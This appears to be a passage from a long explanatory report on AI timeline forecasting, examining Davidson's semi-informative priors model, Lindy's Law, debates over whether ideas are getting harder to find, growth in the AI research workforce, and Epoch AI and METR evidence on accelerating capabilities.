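The wait could depend heavily on how fast the number of researchers grows. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11 percent a year until 2036 and then by 4 percent, the average for US R&D over the previous 80 years. If each breakthrough takes twice the effort of the last, the wait is 17 years at 4 percent growth and 6.3 years at 11 percent.

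But fast growth shortens the wait only if it is faster than the growth during the earlier intervals. If AI research had been growing by 11 percent a year all along, the intervals between its past breakthroughs would already reflect that growth, and a forecaster who shortened the wait again would count it twice. Alexander's conclusion therefore depends on AI research having grown faster than it did before, not just faster than other sciences.

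It also requires k to have stayed about the same, and he gives no estimate of k. The shrinking gaps between his landmarks don't provide one, because the later landmarks may have been smaller and taken less work.

His first claim has mixed support. Chips fit it well, and so do crops, if a steady percentage rise in yields counts as a steady series of advances. The US economy fits it less well, because research effort increased 20-fold but the extra researchers didn't fully offset the difficulty, and productivity growth slowed.

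### Does each advance really take more research?

If k were 1, every breakthrough would take the same number of researcher-years, and the wait between breakthroughs would shrink as the field grew. The case for a constant wait therefore depends on evidence that k is above 1, and critics have disputed that evidence in several ways.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but the same transistor counts also fit the assumption that each idea adds a fixed number. Under that assumption, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold, because the yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971.

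Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measured progress inconsistently. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. But they used percentage growth for crops, even though yields also rose in roughly a straight line. Measured in years of life saved, research productivity fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers.

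Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their paper is about how hard it is to sustain exponential growth. If ever more research produces only linear growth, they argued, exponential growth must be harder still. This is a good defence of their claim about economic growth, but AI forecasters still need to know whether another idea as large as the transformer would take more work than the transformer did. That depends on whether "as large" means the same percentage improvement or the same absolute one. Forecasters who measure progress in effective compute have in practice chosen percentages, because they multiply yearly gains together.

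The number of researchers is also uncertain. Only about a tenth of the patents that the chip maker Intel obtained in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, so much of its research had little to do with Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues' second estimate leaves out such work and shows an eightfold increase in researchers instead of an 18-fold one. Guzey and colleagues add three assumptions, about falling talent, ageing companies and research on other uses of semiconductors, which together turn the eightfold increase into a fall by half.

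They present this as a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues likewise questioned whether anyone believes that as many researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005. The eightfold figure deserves more weight than the fall by half because it rests on an adjustment to the data rather than on guesses. With that figure, each doubling took about 10 percent more research than the last, instead of 14 percent, so k is still above 1.

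A more serious problem for breakthrough-driven forecasts is that chips, crops and heart disease are narrow fields. Computers once used mechanical gears, electrical relays and vacuum tubes. Further research on any of these would bring little today, but the transistor let computing keep advancing. Nicholas Bloom himself said in an interview that individual fields obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear to make up for the slowdown.

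Acquisition Talk, a blog about defence procurement, argues that a new paradigm can overtake an old one with far less effort. In its example, from the Spanish-American War of 1898, only a handful of the many thousands of shells fired by naval guns hit their targets. A couple of years later, a technique for keeping the guns aimed continuously had made them at least a thousand times as effective, and the main obstacle to its adoption was the Navy's culture. The post gives no data on how often such jumps occur, and a technique that needed so little research is an extreme case. But the distinction between old and new paradigms matters for AI, because the chip figures measure how hard it is to continue a trend, while breakthrough-driven forecasts are about how hard it is to find something new.

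To deal with this problem, Bloom and colleagues turned to the whole US economy, where gains from new fields should show up in the total. They estimate that research productivity there fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Guzey and colleagues object that this measure reflects many things besides invention. In the United States it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. They also point out that Italy had lower total factor productivity in 2019 than in 1970, although few people would say its technology had got worse.

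The whole-economy figures still show that new fields did not speed up growth in measured productivity. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, but adds that people have become better at finding them, and that the historical pattern over a much longer period is acceleration. On that view, the wait could stay constant if the two trends offset each other, but this is not a general rule.

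Patents give a more direct count of inventions. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms' efforts to innovate contribute as much to growth as they did four decades ago.

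Asterisk reports that in a 2025 version of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977. The ratio varies so much that the rise is uncertain, but the data seem to rule out a fall as steep as Bloom and colleagues would predict. The study also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977.

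This is the strongest evidence against a k above 1, because a patent that later inventors build on is closer than a rise in crop yields to what AI forecasters mean by a breakthrough. If the research needed per breakthrough is falling, the wait between breakthroughs should keep getting shorter as the field grows, rather than settling at a constant length.

There are two reasons for caution. First, firms may patent more readily than they used to, although that would not easily explain why later patents resemble the breakthrough ones. Second, even a breakthrough patent is usually a much smaller advance than the transformer. The top 5 percent of patents by this measure include frozen foods as well as the telephone. Smaller ideas could remain easy to find while the largest ones became harder to find.

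### Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?

None of these studies measures AI research, and AI may differ from the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. Chip designers run into physical limits, and crop breeders work with plants that evolution has already improved. There may be many more ways to improve AI systems, in which case returns to research would diminish more slowly.

*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for signs of a growing "burden of knowledge". The idea is that as a field solves more problems, newcomers have to learn more before they can solve the next one. As a result, they may specialise, work in larger teams and cite more earlier papers.

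The post's author used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to collect about 328,000 results on AI and related subjects. Journals differ in their habits, so he kept only papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences. That left 5,186 papers from the early 1980s to 2023, and he added 1,422 prominent preprints (papers posted online without waiting for a journal) from 2012 onwards. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose over time, and rose faster in the preprints. Earlier studies had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

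These trends are only indirect evidence. One commenter suggested that graduate students now have to produce more papers and collaborate to do so, which would enlarge teams even if ideas were no harder to find. Expectations about how many papers to cite may also have changed. Unlike the studies of mathematics and economics, this analysis included researchers who had published before, so a growing share of senior academics with many collaborators could have affected the result. The collection of papers also had gaps, with only 48 early papers from one of the field's main conferences, now called NeurIPS.

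The post originally called the results good evidence of a growing burden of knowledge. Its author conceded to the commenter that this was too strong, and called them a weak update to a belief he already held for other reasons. The commenter expected the number of AI papers to have grown faster than the number of researchers, which would suggest that ideas were becoming easier to find. Neither had the figures, which might not have settled the question anyway. Papers vary so much in importance that the number per researcher could rise while the number of breakthroughs fell.

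Measures of what AI systems can do avoid that problem. In computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images, better algorithms had by 2022 been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every nine months, with a margin of error from four months to 25. If that pace was steady and the number of researchers grew by 11 percent a year, as in Davidson's projection, each halving would have taken about 9 percent more research than the last. Given the margin of error, that increase could be as low as 4 percent or as high as 26 percent.

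Those numbers resemble the ones for chips, but they hold only if the pace was steady. If the halvings came faster as the field grew, difficulty rose less, and may not have risen at all. The numbers also mostly describe gradual improvement of known methods. Estimating k for breakthroughs as large as the transformer would require adding up the researcher-years spent finding each one, including work on failed approaches, and there are only a handful to compare.

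## How fast must the field grow before the forecast shortens?

Davidson's 2021 report offers a way to forecast AGI without knowing how much harder each breakthrough is than the last. In his model, growth in the number of AI researchers brings AGI closer only if it exceeds 4.3 percent a year, his figure for the growth of a typical research field.

The report gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, and its definition of AGI also required the system to cost no more than a human doing the same work. That forecast is now outdated, and many forecasters expect AGI far sooner, but the report is still the fullest account of how a growing workforce should change a timeline.

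### Trials and failures

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field, and asked what this person should believe about AGI. Once a year, they hear how much AI research people have done and that no one has yet built AGI, but they learn nothing about what AI systems can do.

The model divides research into equal portions called trials. Every trial has the same chance of producing AGI, but the forecaster doesn't know that chance. In the simplest version, a trial is one calendar year.

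The forecaster starts with a first-trial probability, which is the estimated chance, before any research, that the first trial will succeed. Counting each calendar year as a trial, Davidson chose 1 in 300, which implies a 25 percent chance of AGI within the first century of work. He based it on rough comparisons with other fields. The median time to success was 75 years for 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, but he chose a lower probability than this implies because the list contained only successes. Notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1 in 170 a year, and the rarity of technologies that transform work suggested less than 1 in 130. He thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

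The forecaster also has to decide how quickly failures should lower the estimate. The model sets this with a number of "virtual successes", as if the forecaster had watched some imaginary trials before the real ones began. One virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 are equivalent to having already seen 299 failures and one success. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 real failures as well, which makes one success in 364 trials, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364. In general,

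chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v),

where the first-trial probability is 1 in N, n is the number of real failures and v is the number of virtual successes.

Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1 in 100 and then sees 100 failures. The estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, 1 in 110 with ten, and 1 in 1,100 with a tenth. Davidson thought the forecaster would update too little with ten and too much with a tenth. He preferred a number between a half and one, and used one for most of his results.

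Laplace's rule is the special case with one virtual success and one virtual failure. It gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance in their first ten. Davidson rejected it because ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast.

With his own starting point, the chance of failure is 363/364 in 2021, 364/365 in 2022 and so on, up to 378/379 in 2036. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore

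16 ÷ (299 + 80) = 4.2 percent,

where 16 is the number of years from 2020 to 2036 and 80 is the number from 1956 to 2036. The number of researchers has no effect on this result.

### What to count instead of years

The obvious way to account for the number of researchers is to count each researcher-year as a trial. Growth in the field then has a very large effect on the forecast. When Davidson did this with Laplace's starting point, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 20 percent to 71 percent.

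Davidson rejected this definition because it would keep the yearly chance of AGI at about 10 percent even after a thousand years of failure. A field that grows by 11 percent a year does about a tenth of all its research to date in the latest year, and the model would give AGI about the same chance of arriving that year once the actual failures far outnumber the virtual ones. The model would also put almost all of the probability in a period of about 20 years. He thought nobody knew enough to be that precise, because AGI might take ten or even a thousand times as much research as expected.

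He preferred to count each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial. Going from 10,000 researcher-years to 10,100 is one trial, and so is going from a million to 1,010,000, though that takes a hundred times as much work.

This definition follows from Jones's equation if research has diminishing returns. Each 1 percent increase in total research then raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2 percent if φ is 0.5. Davidson added the assumption that every 1 percent rise in the level of technology is equally likely to produce AGI. He acknowledged that one could instead assume that equal absolute rises are equally likely to produce it, but he saw no sign that each successive 1 percent rise brought impressive breakthroughs more often than the last. Bloom and colleagues disagreed with their critics over the same choice between percentages and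 absolute amounts.

His appendix compares these definitions with a compromise in which the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. A year with 10,000 researchers has only a third more trials than a year with 1,000.

| One trial is | Trials per year, if the workforce grows by a steady percentage | His view |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Grow exponentially | Unreasonable |
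| A 1% step in the number of researchers at work that year | Rise by the same amount each year | Plausible results, but a weaker basis in theory |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years so far | Stay the same | Preferred |

### The threshold of 4.3 percent

With the preferred definition, a steadily growing field completes the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field completes more. To use it, Davidson had to choose the growth rate at which the forecast based on calendar years would be right. He chose 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in US research and development from 1930 to 2014.

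He then set the chance of success per trial so that a field growing at 4.3 percent a year would get exactly the calendar-year forecast. The threshold is therefore his assumption about how fast the fields behind his estimate of 1 in 300 typically grew.

For AI he used 11 percent growth, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers. At that rate the field completes about 2.5 times as many trials a year as at 4.3 percent. The 16 years to 2036 then count as about 40, and the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 count as about 200. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40 ÷ (299 + 200), or 8 percent, about twice the calendar-year figure.

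Davidson's table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 for growth rates from 3 to 21 percent, the range he found in different sources. The last row uses a threshold of 8.6 percent, near the top of the growth rates Bloom and colleagues found in individual fields.

| First-trial probability | Threshold | Calendar years | 3% growth | 7% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 4.3% | 12% | 11% | 14% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
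| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 11% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 8.6% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% |

The choice of threshold can determine whether growth raises or lowers the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 and a field that grows by 7 percent a year, the forecast rises from 4.2 to 6 percent under a threshold of 4.3 percent, but falls to 3.6 percent under a threshold of 8.6 percent. At 11 percent growth, the higher threshold removes most of the increase seen under the lower one.

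There is a good case for the higher threshold. Large fields dominate the national total, so the total could grow by 4.3 percent while a few large fields grew by 1 percent and many small ones by 8 percent. Davidson thought it plausible that smaller fields grow faster on average, which would make 4.3 percent too low for a typical field. Ideally, he would have used the average growth of the fields in his comparisons.

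If a forecaster takes the rate of breakthroughs from AI's own history, the forecast shortens only when the field grows faster than it did in the past. The same growth rate can therefore be fast enough to shorten a forecast based on other fields but too slow to shorten one based on AI's history.

### Why faster growth has a limited effect

The table also shows that each increase in growth adds less to the forecast than the one before. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, going from 4.3 to 11 percent growth adds almost four percentage points. Going from 11 to 21 percent adds only about three, even though the increase in growth is larger.

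The reason is that the model applies the growth rate to the past as well as the future. If a field completes c trials in each year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

16c ÷ (299 + 80c).

As c gets very large, the 299 becomes negligible and the result approaches 16 ÷ 80, or 20 percent. No constant growth rate can raise the forecast above that, because a field that has always grown very fast will do a lot of research by 2036 but has also done a lot already without success.

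The failures lower the forecast even more if AGI may be impossible. When Davidson gave that possibility an initial weight of 20 percent, the forecast fell from 7.9 to 5.7 percent at 11 percent growth, and from 11 to 7.3 percent at 21 percent growth.

Past failures count for less if the early decades of research had no real chance of success. Davidson considered starting the count in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thought the human brain might have. With that start, the forecast at 11 percent growth rises from 8 to 10 percent, and the limit rises from 20 percent to 16 ÷ 36, or 44 percent.

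The limit also depends on how much the forecaster learns from failure. Someone who was certain that 1 in 300 was the right chance for a year of typical growth would ignore the failures since 1956. The forecast would then be about 12 percent at 11 percent growth and 21 percent at 21 percent growth, and it would approach 100 percent as growth increased further.

Breakthroughs, unlike AGI, have already happened several times, so a forecaster can estimate their rate from past successes and has less reason to lower it after each year without one. If breakthroughs have come once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 63 percent. If the field now completes twice as many trials a year as it did over that period, the chance rises to 86 percent. Growth affects a breakthrough-driven forecast much more than the AGI forecast, but only if the number of trials a year has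 doubled since the earlier breakthroughs.

### What a recent surge adds

Davidson concluded that slower growth in the past would change the results "not by too much". One might still expect a surge to have a larger effect in a field that has only just begun to grow quickly, because it has fewer past failures than one that has always grown quickly.

Fewer failures do raise the forecast. But a surge in the number of researchers changes the total number of researcher-years slowly, because one year's work is small compared with that of all the previous decades. If the number of researchers grew by 4.3 percent a year until 2020 and by 21 percent a year afterwards, total researcher-years would grow by less than 5 percent in the first year of the surge. After 16 years, the total would still be growing by only about 16 percent a year.

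With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, this surge gives about a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. The chance is 4.2 percent for a field that keeps growing by 4.3 percent a year, and 11 percent for one that has grown by 21 percent a year since 1956. If the total had sped up as quickly as the workforce, the chance would have been about 17 percent.

The surge matters more to a forecaster who started out more optimistic, because past failures have lowered that forecaster's estimate by more. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, the surge raises the forecast from 16 percent under constant 21 percent growth to 20 percent. With 1 in 50, the forecast reaches 26 percent, so the 20 percent limit holds only when growth has been constant.

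### Growth and size

Like the constant-wait formula, Davidson's model depends on the field's growth rate, not its size, but a sudden change in size still has an effect for a while.

Take again the invented field with 7 percent growth and breakthroughs that each need twice as much research as the last, once its waits have settled at 9.9 years. If L people are at work now, the research they and their successors do in the next t years is

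L × (e^(0.07t) − 1) ÷ 0.07.

The workforce doubles in 9.9 years, when e^(0.07t) reaches 2, so the next breakthrough needs L ÷ 0.07 researcher-years. If the field instead doubles its workforce overnight and then keeps growing by 7 percent a year, it will have done that much research when e^(0.07t) reaches 1.5, which takes 5.8 years.

The next table compares this one-off doubling with a lasting rise in the growth rate from 7 to 14 percent. It gives the number of years from now until each breakthrough.

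| Breakthrough | Growth stays at 7% | Workforce doubles once, then grows by 7% | Growth rises to 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 9.9 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Second | 19.8 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Third | 29.7 | 21.5 | 19.3 |
| Fourth | 39.6 | 30.6 | 24.5 |

After the one-off doubling, the waits are 5.8, 7.3, 8.4 and 9.1 years, with later waits approaching 9.9. In the long run the field is 9.9 years ahead of its old schedule, because it has skipped one doubling of its workforce. Faster growth shortens the first wait less than the one-off doubling does, but later waits keep shrinking towards five years.

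If AGI needs one more breakthrough, a burst of hiring brings it sooner than lasting growth would, but the reverse is true if it needs three. A forecaster who hears that the number of AI researchers has doubled should therefore ask whether the growth will continue.

The effect is similar in Davidson's model. If the number of AI researchers had doubled at the start of 2021 and then continued to grow by 11 percent a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been about 10.5 percent instead of 8 percent.

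In his model, once the workforce stops growing, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total than the year before, so trials become rarer and the chance of AGI rises only slowly. If the workforce grows by 4.3 percent a year until about 2100 and then stays the same size, the chance that AGI has not arrived is 67 percent after 150 years of effort, 60 percent after 300 years and 51 percent after 10,000 years. With 12.9 percent growth until 2100, the figures are 40, 35 and 32 percent.

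### Lindy's Law applied to effort

Alexander didn't say how much the growth of AI research should shorten the waits he calculated with Lindy's Law. One way to estimate this is to apply the rule to research effort instead of calendar years. The median forecast would then be that the next breakthrough takes as many researcher-years as the field has put in since the last one.

Suppose the last breakthrough came a years ago and the workforce has grown at a steady rate g ever since. If L people are at work today, the field has done L × (1 − e^(−ga)) ÷ g researcher-years since then. In the next t years it will do L × (e^(gt) − 1) ÷ g. These amounts are equal when

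t = ln(2 − e^(−ga)) ÷ g.

The following medians are illustrations, not published forecasts. They use Alexander's dates and assume that each growth rate held throughout the period and will continue.

| An idea at least as large as | Median wait in calendar years | With 4.3% growth | With 11% growth | With 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 6.5 years | 4.4 years | 3.0 years |
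| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 9.4 years | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 15 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |

Growth shortens the long waits most. For an idea as large as the transformer, the original rule gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years. With 11 percent growth, the 27 years falls to 9.6.

The justification is similar to the one for the original rule, except that the forecaster looks at a random researcher-year in the gap between breakthroughs rather than a random moment. In a growing field, most researcher-years fall near the end of the gap. A forum commenter on the AGI forecast made the related argument that if the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive grows exponentially, half of them live within about one doubling time of its arrival.

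But the last row of the table is hard to believe. At 20 percent growth, the median wait for an idea as large as the multi-layer perceptron is only half a year longer than for one as large as the transformer. At that rate, the field would have done about half of its research since 1967 in the last three and a half years, so the decades without such an idea have almost no effect on the forecast.

The calculation also counts each researcher-year as one trial, equally likely to produce the breakthrough, a definition Davidson rejected. If each 1 percent increase in total research counts as a trial instead, a steadily growing field completes the same number of trials each year, and Lindy's Law gives the same answer for effort as for calendar years. With 11 percent growth, the median wait for an idea as large as the transformer is therefore 4.4 years if the next idea is no harder to find than the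 last, and nine years if difficulty has risen as fast as effort. If difficulty has risen, but more slowly than effort, the median is between the two.

Davidson had a separate reason to distrust Lindy's Law. If a new building has stood for a month, we shouldn't expect it to stand for only one more, because most buildings last much longer. In the same way, people in 1956 had reason to expect AGI to take a long time. In 2020 Lindy's Law would have given a median wait of 64 years for AGI, but his calendar-year model gave 363. The rule works better when the wait has already lasted much longer than people first expected. It also assumes one virtual success; with half of one, the median wait would be three times as long as the wait so far.

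### Objections to the model

The most common objection is that the chance of success can't have been the same in every trial. Epoch AI, in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), called this assumption somewhat dubious. Forum commenters debated it using the example of the electric light bulb. One pointed out that inventors in ancient Greece could not have made a light bulb however hard they tried, and that people were already making expensive, short-lived electric lamps in the early 19th century, long before Thomas Edison. On this view, the chance of success is close to zero until the necessary knowledge and materials exist, then rises steeply.

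Another commenter replied that Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament and that each test had a similar chance of success. Both descriptions can be right, because Edison's tests covered only the last part of the search. A constant chance is a reasonable assumption for that part but a poor one for the whole history.

Davidson accepted that the assumption was unrealistic but argued that it made little difference to the forecast. He tested a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements, such as breakthroughs. The chance of AGI then starts near zero and rises over several decades. When he kept the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent, the calendar-year forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and to 6.9 percent with 100. The forecast rises because this version moves probability from the early decades to later ones.

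That reply depends on the forecaster not knowing how many achievements are still missing. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs several more breakthroughs, as Steve Newman does, gets a very different answer. Using Laplace's starting point for each achievement, and assuming that people have worked on all of them since 1956, Davidson calculated a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if one is missing, 4 percent if two are and 0.8 percent if three are.

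These figures are probably too low, because the model treats the achievements as independent. If researchers had already completed 997 out of 1,000, the last three might well be easy, but the model's estimate for them would not rise. If the achievements are independent, though, growth matters more when several are missing. Doubling a small chance of each one makes achieving two of them four times as likely, and achieving three eight times as likely.

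One academic reviewer thought Davidson's report should have paid more attention to breakthroughs that have to come in sequence, because the forecaster would need to recalculate the model's inputs after each one. The reviewer also objected to reducing so much uncertainty to a single probability, which can't show how little confidence the forecaster has in it, and preferred to keep a set of weighted estimates. Davidson replied that combining the estimates was the simplest place to start, and agreed that the result was only one perspective on when AGI would arrive.

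Robin Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, contrasted papers that state their assumptions clearly at the start with papers whose readers have to search for them. Anyone who uses the 8 percent figure for 11 percent growth needs to know two assumptions behind it, the threshold of 4.3 percent and the first-trial probability of 1 in 300. The first-trial probability has the larger effect, and varying it alone moves the forecast at 11 percent growth between 3.3 percent and 16 percent. Epoch AI also emphasised how much the results depend on the choice of comparisons with other technologies. Davidson called his own arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

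The model does not account for what AI systems can do, which is its most serious weakness as a guide to dates. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its forecasts for the next few years too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 percent to 4.6 percent. AGI, as he defined it, had not arrived by then. Yet Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

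Growth in the number of researchers can't explain much of that difference. Even at 21 percent growth, the version of the model with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gave only an 11 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years rely mainly on evidence the model leaves out, such as the tasks AI systems can already complete.

Davidson noted that this omission also affects how the model treats growth. People and companies are more likely to join a field when its recent work has succeeded, so a rapid increase in the number of AI researchers is evidence that AI has been making progress. The model accounts for the research the newcomers will do but not for this evidence.

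## How fast has AI research grown, and did progress speed up with it?

AI research has probably grown much faster than the 11 percent a year that Tom Davidson assumed in 2021, and AI systems have also improved faster since 2024. But compute grew even faster than research over the same years, which weakens the evidence for forecasters who expect more researchers to bring breakthroughs sooner.

### How fast the workforce has grown

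Davidson's main source showed the number of peer-reviewed AI papers growing by 11.4 percent a year, and his other sources gave rates from 3 to 21 percent. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports much faster growth, with the number of machine learning papers doubling about every two years, or growing 41 percent a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind each more than tripled their staff.

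| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed AI papers (Davidson, 2021) | 11.4% | 6.4 years | Leaves out unpublished work |
| Davidson's other sources | 3–21% | 3.6–23 years | They don't all measure the same thing |
| Machine learning papers | About 41% | 2 years | Papers vary greatly in importance |
| OpenAI employees, 2021 to March 2025 | About 75–100% | 1–1.3 years | Includes staff who do no research |
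| Anthropic and DeepMind employees, same period | Over 30% | Under 2.7 years | Includes staff who do no research |

The estimate for machine learning papers comes from a 2022 study, so it covers roughly the same years as Davidson's figures. The gap between 41 and 11 percent is therefore due more to which papers each source counts than to any boom since 2021.

A forecast depends heavily on which measure of the field's growth it uses. If each breakthrough takes twice as much work as the last, the wait between breakthroughs eventually equals the time the field takes to double. That is 6.4 years if the field grows 11.4 percent a year, two years if it grows like the count of machine learning papers, and about one year if it grows like OpenAI's staff.

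Paper counts have other faults. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) compared fields in a large online archive and found that the yearly number of papers had grown fastest in AI. Output per author had also risen since November 2022, but mostly because each paper listed more authors. If five researchers who used to write one paper each start signing all five, each appears five times as productive, even though the field has done no more work. The papers in the archive also didn't contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

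Brand also found that the titles and abstracts of AI papers had become more alike, with far more mentions of language models and fewer of other machine learning terms. Much of the new effort has evidently gone into one approach. If the missing idea lies elsewhere, as François Chollet thinks, that effort is less likely to find it.

Paper counts also exclude the work that companies keep secret, which may include their most important results. Headcounts include the people doing that work, but they also include salespeople. And they rise when a company hires someone who was already doing AI research at a university, even though the total number of researchers stays the same. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to say who should count as part of the workforce advancing AI.

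By 2026, headcounts also left out some of the research, because AI agents were doing it. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

### Is the growth unprecedented?

Scott Alexander argues for a shorter wait because, he says, the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace unprecedented in science. Figures from Bloom and colleagues give this claim some support. Research effort grew by about 6.7 percent a year for computer chips and 4.6 to 8.3 percent a year for crops. AI research grew faster than either, even on Davidson's cautious figure.

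But chips and crops were established fields in the decades Bloom and colleagues studied. A fair test would compare AI with other fields during their booms, such as nuclear physics in the 1940s. Small new fields can also grow very fast, since a field of ten people needs only ten recruits to double. AI's growth seems unusual for such a large field, but nobody has shown that it is a record.

Alexander's forecast requires only that AI research grow faster now than it did in the past, and simple arithmetic suggests that it does. If ten people were working on AI in 1956 and between 100,000 and a million are today, the field has grown by an average of 14 to 18 percent a year. If it now doubles every two years, it is growing more than twice as fast as that average.

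This argument is weaker for the most recent intervals. The number of machine learning papers was already doubling every two years by 2022, so the waits for the transformer and for later advances may reflect that faster growth.

### How much faster AI systems have improved

The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models released years apart can be compared. In an early analysis, Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that.

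Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully with four measures of progress. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the index itself, METR's measure of task length and a combined score on mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for all others, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

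Progress on the remaining measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, was steady and didn't speed up. A model gets only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change of pace.

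The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can easily train models on such problems by rewarding correct answers, so progress in other areas may have sped up less.

METR's measure shows a similar change. From 2019 until 2024, the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, which means it roughly tripled each year. Since then it has doubled about every four months, or grown about eightfold each year.

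Part of the change came from revising the test. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days with its original tasks and 131 days with a revised set. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the revised set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

Ryan Greenblatt projected from the same measure that models would reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, but 80,000 Hours reports that the best models had passed 16 hours by September. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks can't give reliable readings above that length, so nobody can say how far past it they were. The same models could complete only three-hour tasks if they had to succeed 80 percent of the time.

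METR's times also come from skilled people who had never seen the project. Someone who worked on it every day would finish sooner, so a 16-hour task may take a company's own engineer much less than two days.

Both measures depend on the choice of unit, as Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips did. A constant doubling time is steady progress when measured in percentages but rapid acceleration when measured in hours. A point on Epoch AI's index has no fixed meaning outside the index, so "twice as fast" describes only the scores, and a forecaster still has to judge how much progress a point represents.

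### The speed-up at Anthropic

The latest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 after METR had 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

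The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made as much progress in a year as in the previous two years.

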